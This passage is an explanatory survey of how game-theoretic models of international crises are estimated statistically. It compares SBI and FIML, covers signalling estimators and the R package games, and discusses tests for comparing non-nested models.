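SBI estimates B's payoffs from the attacked cases alone, while FIML also uses A's moves as evidence about them. In theory, this makes SBI less efficient, meaning its estimates vary more from sample to sample.

The standard errors from the second logit are also too small, because it treats p_B as known when the first logit only estimated it. Bas and colleagues derive a correction for games with two moves, but it becomes impractical for longer games, and they recommend a bootstrap instead. The analyst draws a sample of the same size from the original disputes, with replacement, runs both logits on it, saves A's weights, and repeats this several hundred times. The standard deviation of each weight across the samples is its standard error.

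To compare the two methods, they simulated a game in which one variable enters both players' payoffs. They drew 5,000 samples of 500 disputes and 2,000 samples of 5,000 disputes. These are the results for one of A's weights, whose true value is 1:

| | 500 disputes | 5,000 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| FIML, average estimate | 1.096 | 1.037 |
| FIML, standard deviation of the estimates | 0.224 | 0.061 |
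| FIML, average reported standard error | 0.215 | 0.062 |
| SBI, average estimate | 1.047 | 1.024 |
| SBI, standard deviation of the estimates | 0.227 | 0.065 |
| SBI, average bootstrapped standard error | 0.255 | 0.067 |

SBI loses very little efficiency. Its estimates varied a little more but were less biased, so overall they were slightly closer to the truth. The bootstrapped standard errors were somewhat too large in the smaller samples, which makes the tests conservative.

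FIML's bias is harder to explain. Ten times as much data should cut this kind of small-sample bias to about a tenth, but the bias fell only from 0.096 to 0.037. Numerical problems may be part of the reason. Bas and colleagues point out that the FIML likelihood can be hard to maximise and becomes more like a step function as the sample and the noise get smaller, whereas a logit likelihood has a single smooth peak. Their table doesn't include B's weights, but they say that SBI's standard errors for those weights are larger than FIML's, as expected.

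SBI is also fast, and it keeps more of the data when values are missing. A FIML program usually discards a dispute if any variable in the game is missing, while SBI can still use that dispute to estimate B's payoffs if the missing variable concerns only A. If the analyst specifies A's payoffs badly, FIML may distort B's payoffs to help explain A's moves. SBI avoids this because it estimates B's payoffs first. In both methods, errors in B's payoffs affect the estimates of A's. Since both methods converge on the same estimates when the model is right, a large difference between them in a big sample is a reason to doubt the model.

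Bas and colleagues also tried both methods on real data, from David Leblang's 2003 study of speculative attacks on currencies. Traders decide whether to attack a pegged exchange rate, and if they do, the government either defends the currency or devalues. The data cover 7,240 months in democracies with pegged currencies, and traders attacked in 88 of them. Several variables, such as elections and the government's ideology, appear only in the government's payoffs, so the model has the kind of exclusion restrictions it needs.

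The two methods fit equally well, with log-likelihoods that differ by only 0.05, and they agree closely on most of the traders' weights. The paper describes the differences between the methods as tiny, but their estimates of the government's weights differ noticeably. The table shows some of these estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Government's willingness to defend | FIML | SBI |
|---|---|---|
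| Campaign or election period | 1.66 (0.75) | 2.23 (0.93) |
| Right-wing government | −0.94 (0.45) | −1.55 (0.65) |
| Interest rates | 1.93 (0.64) | 1.33 (0.69) |
| Foreign exchange reserves | 0.31 (0.17) | 0.59 (0.21) |

The estimates agree in sign and statistical significance, and most differ by about one standard error or less. But two rather different descriptions of what governments want fit the records equally well, so 88 attacks are too few to determine these weights precisely.

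The 7,152 months without an attack may give FIML little information about whether the government would defend or devalue. Traders who hold back are reacting partly to what they expect the government to do, but their decisions contain little information about its choice if they do not much care which it makes. The estimated constants in the traders' payoffs for the two responses, −3.66 and −3.14, do not differ significantly.

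### The *games* package

Kenkel and Signorino put both methods into *games*, a free package for the statistical language R. It covers a model of ultimatum bargaining, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it, and three game trees: the deterrence game and two larger trees with four outcomes, one for two players and one for three. By default, the package finds starting values by SBI and then maximises the full likelihood, which avoids much of FIML's trouble with bad starting values. Users can choose between probit and logit and between agent error and private information. The package can also bootstrap standard errors, plot fitted probabilities and look for a better maximum if the first search stopped at a local one.

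According to RDocumentation, the program for the deterrence game guards against some unidentified models by stopping with an error if any variable or constant appears in all three of A's payoffs. After fitting, it reports whether the log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction from the estimates. If it does, no neighbouring set of weights fits equally well. A distant set could still fit as well or better, and neither check shows whether the analyst had good reasons for leaving a variable out.

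The example on the same page, which uses the nineteenth-century disputes that Leemann re-analysed, shows how much depends on those reasons. The user writes one formula per payoff:

- A's payoff from the status quo depends on its revisionist aims and on a score for alliance similarity.
- A's payoff from a concession is zero.
- A's payoff from war depends on its type of regime.
- B's payoff from war depends on the balance of forces and on its own type of regime.

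The model passes the software's test because nothing appears in all three of A's payoffs and two variables enter only B's. One of those two is the balance of forces, so in this specification A cares about relative strength only because it affects whether B will fight, not because it affects who would win. Few theories of war are consistent with that. It would be more plausible to put the balance in A's payoff from war as well, but B's regime would then be the only variable that affects p_B without entering A's payoffs.

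Version 1.1.2, the latest release of Signorino and Kenkel's package *Statistical Estimation of Game-Theoretic Models*, is about twelve years old. An extension by Signorino and Crisman-Cox, *ccrismancox/games2*, adds methods for data sets in which some estimates would otherwise go to infinity.

### Moves that nobody recorded

Both SBI and the standard FIML likelihood need a record of every move. Historians have good lists of civil wars, but no comparable lists of the occasions when an opposition group considered rebelling and decided against it, or when a government gave in before the fighting started. Nieman (2015), in *Statistical Analysis of Strategic Interaction with Unobserved Player Actions*, derived a strategic probit for such data, which econometricians call partially observable.

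In the deterrence game's terms, A is now the opposition, which chooses whether to rebel, and B is the government, which represses the rebellion or gives way. Civil war requires rebellion and repression, and its probability is p_A · p_B. A country at peace may have had no rebellion, or a rebellion that the government bought off. These two outcomes look identical in the data, so the likelihood contains only their combined probability, 1 − p_A · p_B.

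With y equal to 1 for civil war and 0 for peace, the log-likelihood is

ln L = Σ [y · ln(p_A · p_B) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p_A · p_B)].

The formula for p_A still contains p_B, since the opposition anticipates the government's response. SBI is impossible here, because its first step needs a record of B's choices, and the analyst has to estimate everything at once. With the estimates in hand, the analyst can calculate how likely it is that a peaceful year concealed a rebellion and a concession:

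p_A(1 − p_B) / (1 − p_A · p_B).

Nieman compared his estimator with two alternatives, in simulations and on civil wars, and found advantages over both. The first was an ordinary regression for yes-or-no outcomes, which treats all peaceful cases alike. The second was a split-population model, which distinguishes peaceful countries where civil war could not happen from those where it could have but did not. Like the strategic probit, the split-population model has two equations, but it does not represent players anticipating each other's moves.

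His later article, *Strategic Binary Choice Models with Partial Observability* (Nieman 2018), gives a logit version and applies it to pollution. A firm decides whether to pollute, a regulator decides whether to impose a sanction, and the data record only the sanctions. Nieman points out that such data are not missing at random. The firm's choice goes unrecorded exactly when no sanction follows, so dropping the incomplete cases would leave only polluters that the regulator had punished.

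The likelihood is the same for two very different countries if they have the same rate of civil war. Suppose the rate is 18%. The opposition might rebel 20% of the time and the government repress 90% of rebellions, or the opposition might rebel 90% of the time and the government repress only 20% of rebellions. The chance that a peaceful case includes an unobserved rebellion is about 2% in the first country and 88% in the second. One observed frequency cannot determine two probabilities, so the analyst needs variables to separate them, along with assumptions about whose payoffs those variables enter.

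Such variables can help in two ways. If some governments are practically certain to repress, the rate of civil war in their countries equals the rate of rebellion, so the analyst can learn the opposition's behaviour from those cases. If some oppositions are practically certain to rebel, the rate of war equals the rate of repression. But data sets may contain few cases of either kind. The analyst must then rely on the assumed shape of the curves and believe, for example, that the size of the army influences rebels only through what they expect the government to do.

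Because civil war is rare, the shape of the curves is weak evidence about the players' payoffs. Suppose an economic crisis triples the odds of rebellion. If governments repress every rebellion and the opposition rebels in 1% of normal years, civil war occurs in 1% of normal years and 2.94% of crisis years. If governments repress half of all rebellions and the opposition rebels in 2% of normal years, the rates are 1% and 2.88%. Telling these cases apart at the usual 5% level would take more than 300,000 country-years of crisis, even if everything else were known exactly. There have been roughly ten thousand country-years of any kind since 1945.

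## 2003 to 2014: signalling games, in which early moves reveal private information

Lewis and Schultz built their 2003 estimator on a crisis game in which B can learn about A from A's threat, which is impossible when the disturbances are independent.

### Challenge, resist, fight or retreat

State A either leaves the status quo alone or challenges B with a threat of force. If challenged, B concedes or resists. If B resists, A either fights or retreats. A's payoff from retreating represents audience costs. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, a later study of repeated conflicts, defines these as the costs that leaders incur for backing down before their opponents. The idea goes back to James Fearon's 1994 work, in which citizens punish a leader who makes a threat and doesn't carry it out.

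A small example shows why A might bluff and what B can learn. Suppose one government in five is resolute, meaning it would rather fight than retreat, and B can't tell which ones are. A gains 1 if B concedes and loses 1 if A retreats. War is worth 0 to a resolute A and much less to an irresolute one. B gets 0 if it concedes, gains 1 if A retreats and loses 1 in a war.

If only resolute governments made challenges, B would always concede, so irresolute ones would gain by bluffing. If all the irresolute ones bluffed, four in five challengers would retreat when resisted, so B would resist. In equilibrium, a quarter of irresolute governments bluff. Half of all challengers are then resolute, so B does equally well by conceding and by resisting. B resists half of the challenges, which leaves irresolute governments indifferent between bluffing and not challenging. A challenge raises B's estimate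 that A will fight from 20% to 50%.

If A loses 3 instead of 1 by retreating, just as many governments bluff, but B resists only a quarter of the challenges and the rest succeed. In this sense, a leader can benefit from facing a public that punishes retreat.

Lewis and Schultz replaced the two kinds of government with a continuous range. A's payoffs from war and from retreat, and B's payoff from war, each have an average that both players know and a normal disturbance with variance 1. Only the player who receives the payoff knows its disturbance. A sees both of its disturbances before it moves, and they stay the same throughout the crisis. The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player acts optimally given its beliefs and uses Bayes' rule to update them after every move.

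Set A's payoff from the status quo and B's payoff from conceding to zero. Let V_A be A's payoff from a concession, and let W_A and R_A be its average payoffs from war and retreat. W_B is B's average payoff from war, and G is B's payoff if A retreats. If B resists with probability p_R, A challenges when the better of its two last options is worth more than

c = −V_A · (1 − p_R) / p_R.

Three probabilities then describe the equilibrium:

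p_C = 1 − Φ(c − W_A) · Φ(c − R_A)

p_F = Pr(A's payoff from war exceeds both c and its payoff from retreat) / p_C

p_R = Φ[W_B + G · (1 − p_F) / p_F]

Here p_C is the probability that A challenges, and p_F is the probability that a challenger will fight if B resists. B can't observe A's disturbances, so after a challenge B believes that A will fight with probability p_F if B resists. The outcome probabilities are 1 − p_C for the status quo, p_C(1 − p_R) for a concession, p_C · p_R(1 − p_F) for a retreat and p_C · p_R · p_F for war.

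Backward induction can't solve these equations, because B's response depends on which governments make challenges, and that depends on B's response. A computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing. Suppose V_A = 1, W_A = −1, R_A = −2, W_B = 0 and G = 1. If the first guess is p_R = 0.5, the next values are 0.591 and 0.579, and the sequence settles at 0.580. The table keeps all of these payoffs except R_A.

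| A's average payoff from retreat | B's estimate that A will fight, before a challenge | After a challenge | A challenges | B resists | Concession | A retreats | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 19% | 58% | 100% | 0% | 47% | 11% |
| −1 | 50% | 50% | 37% | 84% | 6% | 16% | 16% |
| −2 | 76% | 83% | 45% | 58% | 19% | 4% | 22% |
| −3 | 92% | 97% | 49% | 51% | 24% | 1% | 25% |

As retreat gets more costly, B concedes more often, and wars become more common too, because fewer governments retreat when B does resist.

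B learns surprisingly little from a challenge. It learns that at least one of A's last two options is tolerable, but not which one. If the two have the same average payoff, as in the row for −1, B learns nothing about what A will do. If retreat carries no penalty on average, a challenge makes B think that A is less likely to fight, since most governments that make challenges can retreat with little penalty. In the row for −2, B would resist 62% of the time if it ignored the information in the challenge, compared with 58% if it used it.

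### Which payoffs the crisis game reveals

The game has four outcomes and two players, so there are eight payoffs. As in the deterrence game, B's payoff from the status quo does not affect either player's choices, and one payoff per player is fixed as a reference point, which leaves five unknown payoffs. If these were the same in every crisis, they could not be estimated, because the data would contain only three independent frequencies.

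The analyst therefore needs variables that shift some payoffs and not others. Bas and colleagues, who later re-estimated the game, followed the rules in Lewis and Schultz's appendix. They fixed two constants at zero, the one in A's payoff for the status quo and the one in B's payoff for a retreat by A, and they left each variable out of at least one of each state's payoffs. For an unpublished 2005 study, Lewis and Schultz also required that on average A prefer a concession to the status quo and that B prefer a retreat by A to conceding. Bas and colleagues dropped this requirement, arguing that a statistical model should allow for cases that theory rules out.

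A's last move mainly reveals the gap between its payoffs from war and from retreat. How low both payoffs are has to be estimated from how rarely A challenges. This is a weakness when most observations are peaceful. If two states have nothing to quarrel about, the model can explain their peace only by giving A a low payoff from a concession or very low payoffs from both war and retreat. A large estimated audience cost may therefore partly reflect the absence of a dispute.

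### Wand's criticism

Lewis and Schultz compared their estimator with a quantal response version of the same game, in which B can't learn from a challenge, and attributed the differences to signalling. Wand (2005), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Choice*, argued that the differences came from the assumed distribution of player types (the private payoffs that players might have) rather than from signalling and updating.

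The payoffs in the row for −1 show how this can happen, because B learns nothing there in either model. The chance of a concession is 6% in the signalling model and 15% if independent disturbances of variance 1 attach to every available move instead. In the signalling model, B's only private payoff is for war, which follows resistance half the time, so B chooses fairly consistently and resists 84% of challenges. With a disturbance on each of its moves, B chooses less consistently and resists 64%. Comparing how well the two models fit would mostly test where the disturbances belong.

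Schultz and Lewis (2005), in *Learning about Learning*, replied that the issues Wand raised bear on how to build and interpret structural models, and that Wand's work had led them to consider their estimator's properties more carefully. Wand's point seems right, because if a signalling model allows B to learn only a little, learning can't explain a large difference between that model and another.

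A more basic problem would remain even with more data of the same kind. The amount of updating is the difference between B's estimates, before and after a challenge, of the chance that A would fight. Records contain evidence on the later estimate, because they show how often challengers fought when B resisted. The earlier estimate covers all governments, including those that never made a challenge, and nobody has observed whether those governments would have fought. The analyst has to infer it from the assumed distribution of private payoffs. Suppose both players know A's payoff from retreating, and only its payoff from war is private. With an average war payoff of −1 and a retreat payoff of −2, only governments that will fight make challenges, and B's estimate rises from 84% to 100%. When the retreat payoff was private too, the estimate rose from 76% to 83%.

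### Estimators that allow more learning

Esarey, Mukherjee and Moore (2008), in *Strategic interaction and interstate crises*, combined learning with noisy choice. In their Bayesian quantal response model, states have lasting private characteristics, such as resolve or audience costs, and opponents update their beliefs about these after each move. The model can be used to estimate how much these characteristics influence behaviour. Because states also make mistakes, a single move rarely reveals their characteristics with certainty. Suppose that 20% of states are resolute, and that resolute states challenge 90% of the time and irresolute ones 30% of the time. A challenge then raises the opponent's estimate of the probability that the challenger is resolute from 20% to 43%. In a model without noise where only resolute states made challenges, it would rise to 100%.

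Whang (2010), in *Empirical Implications of Signaling Models*, argued that existing statistical models based on perfect Bayesian equilibrium allow "very little, if any, belief updating", and he offered an estimator meant to calculate the correct amount. According to Bas and colleagues, his approach allows a player's private payoffs for different outcomes to be correlated. The correlation determines what B can learn from A's challenge. If A's private payoffs for war and retreat always rose and fell by the same amount, B could learn nothing from a challenge about which of the two A would choose at its last move.

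In a laboratory, researchers can measure beliefs directly. Tingley and Wang, in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, had people play the crisis game, varied the first mover's cost of backing down, and paid players for accurately reporting their beliefs about their opponents. Players did update their beliefs. This is better evidence of learning than any comparison of likelihoods, although the stakes were small. However, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, varied payoffs, group size and voting rules in a similar experiment and found that behaviour departed from perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

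### Knowing one's own future preferences

The correlated agent model of Bas and colleagues estimates how well A foresees its own later payoffs. It represents A by two agents, one for each of its moves. The agents have the same average payoffs, and their private payoffs have a correlation ρ. Signalling models in effect fix ρ at 1 (perfect foresight), and models with independent disturbances fix it at 0.

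Let ε be the amount by which A's private payoff from war currently exceeds its private payoff from retreat. A's forecast of whether it will fight is

Φ[(W_A − R_A + ρε) / √(2 − 2ρ²)].

Suppose war is worth 0.5 more than retreat on average, and ε is 1. A estimates its chance of fighting at 64% if ρ is 0, 79% if ρ is 0.5 and 99% if ρ is 0.9. B can't see ε and has to infer what it can from A's challenge.

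Bas and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 10,000 observations at each of four correlations and fitted three models to each sample. In the case they report, A gains 6 from a concession and loses 4 on average from a retreat and 4.5 from a war. Before any challenge, B puts the probability that A would fight at 36%.

| True ρ | B's estimate after a challenge | True chance that A challenges | Estimated with ρ fixed at 0 | Estimated with perfect foresight | Estimated by the correlated model |
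|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 38% | 38% | 35% | 38% |
| 0.35 | 34% | 21% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.65 | 26% | 2% | 28% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 31% | 13% | 32% | 16% | 12% |

A challenge again makes B think A is less likely to fight, because retreat is slightly better than war. B then resists more, governments that would mind retreating stop making challenges, and the remaining challengers look even less likely to fight. The same feedback can give the game several equilibria. Even modest learning can therefore greatly change how often challenges happen, and a model without learning may badly misestimate that rate.

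The correlation is hard to estimate in small samples. When its true value was 0.5, the average estimate from 250 observations was 0.37 in one set of simulations and 0.24 in another. With 5,000 observations, the averages were 0.50 and 0.47.

The real data, from Lewis and Schultz's 2005 study, were much sparser. They covered 1919 to 1931 and contained 2,187 observations, only 93 of them crises. B conceded in 44 crises, A retreated in 12, and A fought in 37. The table gives some of the estimates, with standard errors in brackets. All the variables have an average of zero, so the constants describe an average pair of states.

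| | Perfect foresight (Lewis and Schultz) | One ρ for all challengers | ρ varies with A's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's payoff from a concession, constant | 1.77 (1.27) | 0.76 (2.46) | 3.56 (7.68) |
| A's payoff from retreat, constant | −4.06 (1.08) | −5.47 (1.92) | −8.26 (7.20) |
| Effect of A being a democracy on that payoff | −0.76 (0.33) | −1.20 (0.60) | −1.77 (1.09) |
| A's payoff from war, constant | −3.62 (1.08) | −4.94 (1.92) | −7.42 (7.17) |
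| Effect of A being a democracy on that payoff | −0.79 (0.30) | −1.35 (0.42) | −1.76 (0.99) |
| Log-likelihood | −418.90 | −416.64 | −399.81 |

Bas and colleagues conclude that audience costs exist and are higher for democracies. The estimates support higher costs for democracies only when A's payoff from retreat is compared with its payoff from the status quo. Democracy lowers A's payoffs from retreat and war by nearly the same amount, which implies that democracies make fewer challenges but are no less likely to retreat once B resists. Audience cost theory predicts that they will be less likely to retreat.

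A likelihood ratio test rejected perfect foresight in favour of a single estimated ρ (p = 0.03), but the test may not isolate foresight. Bas and colleagues put a disturbance on every payoff. With the perfect-foresight estimates and ρ = 1, their formulas imply that an average A challenges about 21% of the time, whereas challenges occur in 4% of the observations. If only the payoffs for war and retreat contain private information, as in Lewis and Schultz's 2003 model, the same estimates imply about 6%. The perfect-foresight column therefore seems to rest on different assumptions about the noise, so the comparison is open to Wand's criticism.

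The correlated model also predicted A's last move correctly 76% to 79% of the time, compared with 59% for perfect foresight. But 37 of the 49 challengers that met resistance fought, so always guessing "fight" would be right 76% of the time.

The single estimate of ρ is about 0.57, with a confidence interval from almost −1 to almost 1. Bas and colleagues therefore let ρ depend on A's population, reasoning that opinion in a large country is less likely to shift between moves. They report a correlation of 0.26 for a challenger of average population and 0.99 for the most populous one. They also expected democracies to have a lower ρ because their leaders change regularly, but the estimated effect was positive and not significant.

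The evidence for the population effect is mixed. Its coefficient is barely significant (p = 0.054), yet adding it raises the log-likelihood by almost 17, which would normally indicate a highly significant effect. This discrepancy suggests that the likelihood has an awkward shape or that one of the searches for its maximum stopped too early. The estimates also imply a negative ρ for any challenger with less than about a third of the typical population. A small state that was unusually keen on war at the start would then tend to be unusually reluctant later, which is hard to explain as a lack of foresight. Population might instead affect payoffs directly, for instance because large states are more frightening. Bas and colleagues included relative military capabilities in the payoffs instead of population, and found that the estimates became more fragile when the same measure of power entered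 both the payoffs and ρ.

The estimates that let ρ vary with population imply that a challenge from an average state raises the probability B assigns to A fighting from about 72% to 75%. Even perfect foresight would raise it only to about 77%. Under the perfect-foresight estimates, combined with Lewis and Schultz's assumptions about private information, it rises from 62% to 74%. Both probabilities after a challenge are close to the 76% of resisted challengers that did fight, and the two sets of estimates differ mainly on the governments that never made a challenge.

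The effect on behaviour is also modest. As A's population rises from about 220,000 to about 510 million, the smallest and largest values in the data, B's chance of resisting falls by 11 percentage points and the chance of a concession rises by 9. Part of that change comes from the negative correlations that the model assigns to small states.

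## 2007 to 2014: the case for ordinary regressions, and how fit is compared

Estimators like the correlated agent model need special software and large samples, and their results can depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Clifford Carrubba, Amy Yuen and Christopher Zorn argued for a simpler method (*In Defense of Comparative Statics*, Political Analysis, 2007). They agreed that researchers should account for strategic behaviour, but advised deriving a game's comparative statics correctly and then testing them with ordinary logit or probit. They thought it mattered little whether the game included randomness, and concluded from a comparison that their procedure and Signorino's performed almost identically.

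### Deriving the interactions

In the deterrence game, the procedure starts with A's expected payoff from attacking. Let z be B's resolve, with weight γ in B's payoff from standing firm. A small increase in z changes A's expected payoff at the rate

γ · p_B(1 − p_B) · [U_A(SF) − U_A(BD)].

If γ is positive, the direction depends only on the bracket, which is A's preference between war and a concession. The regression must therefore include products of z and the variables that affect A's payoffs.

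Adding the right product can repair the logit completely. In an earlier example, A valued a concession at either 2 or −2 and war at zero, and a logit of attacks on x₁ (the value of the concession) and z showed no effect of resolve. The game's log-odds of attack in that example are 1.76 and 0.24 when A wants the concession and −1.76 and −0.24 when it does not. This weighted sum reproduces all four exactly:

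0.5x₁ − 0.19x₁z.

The prediction to test is that the weight on the product is negative. A negative estimate is evidence that resolve deters governments that want the concession, and the analyst can obtain it with standard statistical software.

With continuous variables the match is only approximate, but it can still be close. Take the simulation by Signorino and Yilmaz in which all three true weights are 1 and the variables run from −2 to 2. A straight line through the curve for B's response, 0.5 + 0.21z, suggests the logit

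0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.21z(x₂ − x₁).

The regression that includes the product terms gives attack probabilities that are always within three percentage points of the game's. Without those terms, the error reaches about 32 points. So the claim that the regression and the game perform almost identically is believable for data like these.

However, this depends on the range of the variables. If they run from −10 to 10, B's response is close to a step, and even the best straight line, about 0.5 + 0.07z, describes it badly. When A values a concession at −6 and war at 1, and z is 2, the chance of attack is 54% in the game but 18% in a logit built from this line. More products and powers would help, but they would add coefficients to estimate.

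### What a deterministic game implies about probabilities

Signorino responded in the same issue with *On Formal Theory and Statistical Methods* (2007). Among other things, he objected to the claim that a deterministic game is good enough as a source of predictions. Such a game has no probabilities that could rise or fall. An analyst can work out when A would switch from attacking to holding back, but needs an assumption about randomness to say how often A attacks.

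Assuming that choices are noisy can change the prediction. Suppose A values the status quo at 0, a concession at 3 and war at 1. Without noise, A attacks whatever B intends to do, so B's resolve has no effect on A's choice. With logistic disturbances, A attacks 95% of the time if B is sure to back down and 73% of the time if B is sure to fight. An analyst who derived "no effect" from the deterministic game would treat that drop as evidence against the game.

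The gap is wider when the outcome of interest is war. With payoffs of 2 for a concession and −2 for war, the deterministic game never produces a war at any level of resolve. With noise, the chance of war rises with resolve as long as

(1 − p_A) · p_B · [U_A(BD) − U_A(SF)] < 1

and falls after that. Here the bracket is 4, so the peak comes where both probabilities are one half, which agrees with the table for the 1999 model. If the bracket were smaller than 1, war would become more likely with resolve throughout. The direction of the effect therefore depends on how large A's payoffs are relative to the noise. Knowing that A prefers a concession to war isn't enough. An analyst could add z² to the regression and let the data locate a peak, but then the game would no longer be predicting whether the peak should fall inside the sample.

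In the same year, Bas and colleagues explained more precisely when the deterministic solution is a useful guide. If the noise is extremely small relative to the payoffs, the statistical equilibrium often looks like a smoothed version of the deterministic solution. With more noise the two may look very different, because each player's choice probabilities affect the other's expected payoffs.

This objection seems right, but much of the proposal still holds. Carrubba and colleagues recommended deriving the comparative statics correctly, and an analyst can derive them from a game with noise. For A's decision to attack, the direction of an effect then depends only on the order of A's payoffs, and an ordinary regression with the right product terms is a fair test. But for war, deriving the direction often requires the estimates that the derivation was supposed to replace.

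### What the payoffs add

Signorino's other objection was that an ordinary regression does not estimate the payoffs. In the first example, the concession and resolve each have a weight of 1 in the game, but their weights in the logit are 0.5 and −0.19. An analyst who knows the game can work out its weights from the logit's, but only by using the formula for B's response, which amounts to estimating the strategic model.

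This matters most for predictions about conditions outside the data. If z rises to 4 in that example, an A that wants the concession attacks 51% of the time in the game, because B almost always fights and a war is worth the same to A as the status quo. The logit predicts 37%, although it fitted every case in the sample perfectly. At z = 6, the game gives 50% and the logit gives 22%.

It also matters for changes in policy. In the 2,000 made-up disputes, A attacks 72% of defenders without an ally and 22% of those with one, and B's chance of standing firm is 27% and 82%, respectively. If a new security guarantee made defenders without an ally stand firm 95% of the time, A's estimated payoffs of 2 and −2 would give an expected payoff of −1.8 from attacking one of them. A would then attack 14% of the time, and war would break out in 13.5% of these disputes, down from 19.3%. A logit of attacks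 on alliances contains only the two attack rates it was fitted to, with no way to enter the new probability of 95%.

That forecast depends on the game's assumptions that the guarantee affects A only through B's behaviour, that A believes it, and that A's payoffs stay the same. But a government might well see the guarantee itself as a threat. An ordinary regression avoids such assumptions, since an analyst can test whether resolve deters attackers without specifying every payoff in the game tree. However, many different games imply the same direction of effect, so finding it does little to distinguish between them.

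Carrubba, Yuen and Zorn published a short reply, and the exchange ended there. They had a good case that researchers can often test a directional prediction with logit. That case doesn't extend to estimating how much governments value outcomes, or to forecasting the effects of a policy that no government has tried. Signorino's case was strongest for those two purposes, but much published work on conflict has neither aim.

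### Why the share of correct predictions misleads

To compare how well models fit, researchers often report the share of cases each predicts correctly, where a model's prediction is the outcome to which it gives the highest probability. This measure is nearly useless when one outcome is much more common than the others. In the currency data that Bas and colleagues re-analysed, traders attacked in 88 of 7,240 months, so always predicting "no attack" would be right 98.8% of the time.

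The share of correct predictions also discards most of the information in a model's predicted probabilities. A probability of 51% and one of 99% count equally if the outcome occurs. The log-likelihood adds −0.67 for the first and −0.01 for the second. It penalises confident mistakes heavily, adding −4.6 when the model gave the actual outcome a 1% chance.

Log-likelihoods are easy to compare when one model is a special case of the other. The analyst tests whether the extra coefficients improve the fit by more than chance would. A strategic model and a logit with interactions are usually non-nested, meaning that neither is a special case of the other.

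### The Vuong and Clarke tests

The economist Quang Vuong, whose early work with Paul Bjorn on couples' employment Signorino had cited, proposed a test for this situation in 1989. For each dispute, take the probability that each model gives to the outcome that occurred, and let d be the difference between the two logarithms:

d_i = ln f₁(y_i) − ln f₂(y_i).

A positive d means that the first model did better on that dispute. With n disputes, and k₁ and k₂ coefficients in the two models, the statistic is

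V = [Σ d_i − ½(k₁ − k₂) · ln n] / (ω̂ · √n),

where ω̂ is the standard deviation of the d's. The middle term is a penalty for extra coefficients, taken from the Bayesian information criterion. If the models are equally good, V is approximately standard normal in large samples. A value above 1.96 favours the first model at the 5% level, and one below −1.96 favours the second. Anything in between leaves the question open.

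Kevin Clarke, Signorino's colleague at Rochester, proposed a test that uses only the signs of these differences. Count the disputes in which the first model does better, after spreading the penalty evenly:

B = number of disputes with d_i − (k₁ − k₂) · ln n / (2n) > 0.

If the models are equally good, B should behave like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. The test is called distribution-free because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of the d's.

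Vuong's and Clarke's tests can disagree in small samples. Suppose there are 20 disputes and two models with the same number of coefficients. The first model's log-likelihood is higher by 0.1 in 17 disputes and lower by 0.3 in the other three. V is 1.25, which is inconclusive. Clarke's test counts 17 successes in 20, and a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 0.3% of the time. A few large differences can inflate ω̂ so much that Vuong's test does not detect a consistent pattern.

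Clarke and Signorino (2010), in *Discriminating Methods*, applied both tests to simulated data from strategic and non-strategic models. Both tests could tell the two kinds of model apart, though to varying degrees. The distribution-free test had greater relative power in small samples, which is useful because many data sets on crises are small. Both tests only compare one model with another, so they can favor one even when both describe politics badly.

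Vuong's test also has a weakness when the two models nearly coincide, because all the d's are then close to zero and the formula divides one tiny number by another. This can easily happen with strategic models. If nothing in the data shifts B's response, A's decision follows an ordinary linear logit and the two models are identical, so they overlap even though neither contains the other. Shi (2015), in *A nondegenerate Vuong test*, showed that the classical tests do not reliably keep the rate of false positives at the chosen level in such cases, and offered a one-step test that does. On existing voter turnout data, the new test could lead to different conclusions about which model was better.

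Kenkel and Signorino included non-nested comparisons in the *games* package. According to RDocumentation, its functions for both tests apply the penalty for extra coefficients and stop with an error if the two models do not have the same outcome variable, in the same order. A strategic model of the deterrence game and a logit of war break this rule, because the first predicts three outcomes and the second predicts two. To compare them, the analyst has to add the strategic model's probabilities for the status quo and a concession. For example, probabilities of 0.62, 0.14 and 0.24 become 0.76 for no war and 0.24 for war.

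Both tests also force a choice of one model for the whole data set. Imai and Tingley (2010) described this as "all or nothing" and argued that no single theory can explain everything. They proposed finite mixture models, which assume that each theory generated some share of the observations and estimate that share. With two theories the log-likelihood is

Σ ln[π · f₁(y_i) + (1 − π) · f₂(y_i)],

where π is the share belonging to the first. Suppose that π is 0.6, and that the game gives one dispute's outcome a probability of 0.5 and the logit gives it 0.2. The chance that the game generated this dispute is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.08), or 79%. The approach would suit conflict data if some governments calculate their opponent's response and others act from habit. It also asks more of the data, because the analyst has to estimate both models and the share at once.

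### Currency attacks

The package includes David Leblang's data on speculative attacks, so anyone can compare models on a real strategic problem. According to RDocumentation's *leblang2003* page, the data cover 90 countries from 1985 to 1998, with one observation per country per month.

The package's script for the replication, *inst/examples/leblang2003.r*, fits the deterrence game with normal disturbances and private information. Traders move first, and their payoff from leaving the currency alone depends on eight variables:

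- capital controls
- foreign exchange reserves
- overvaluation of the currency
- growth in domestic credit
- American interest rates
- debt service
- contagion from attacks elsewhere
- earlier attacks on the same currency

Their payoffs from the government's two possible responses are constants. The government's choice between those responses depends on unified party control, exports, the months before and after an election, a right-wing government, real interest rates, capital controls and reserves. The model has 19 coefficients in total.

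An analyst might compare this game with two ordinary probits. If the probit for attacks used every variable from both lists, it would have 15 coefficients, and the probit for the government's response would have nine, so the pair would have five more coefficients than the game. With 7,240 months, the penalty for those five is 2.5 × ln 7,240, or about 22 points of log-likelihood. The probits' combined log-likelihood would have to exceed the game's by that much to tie with it.

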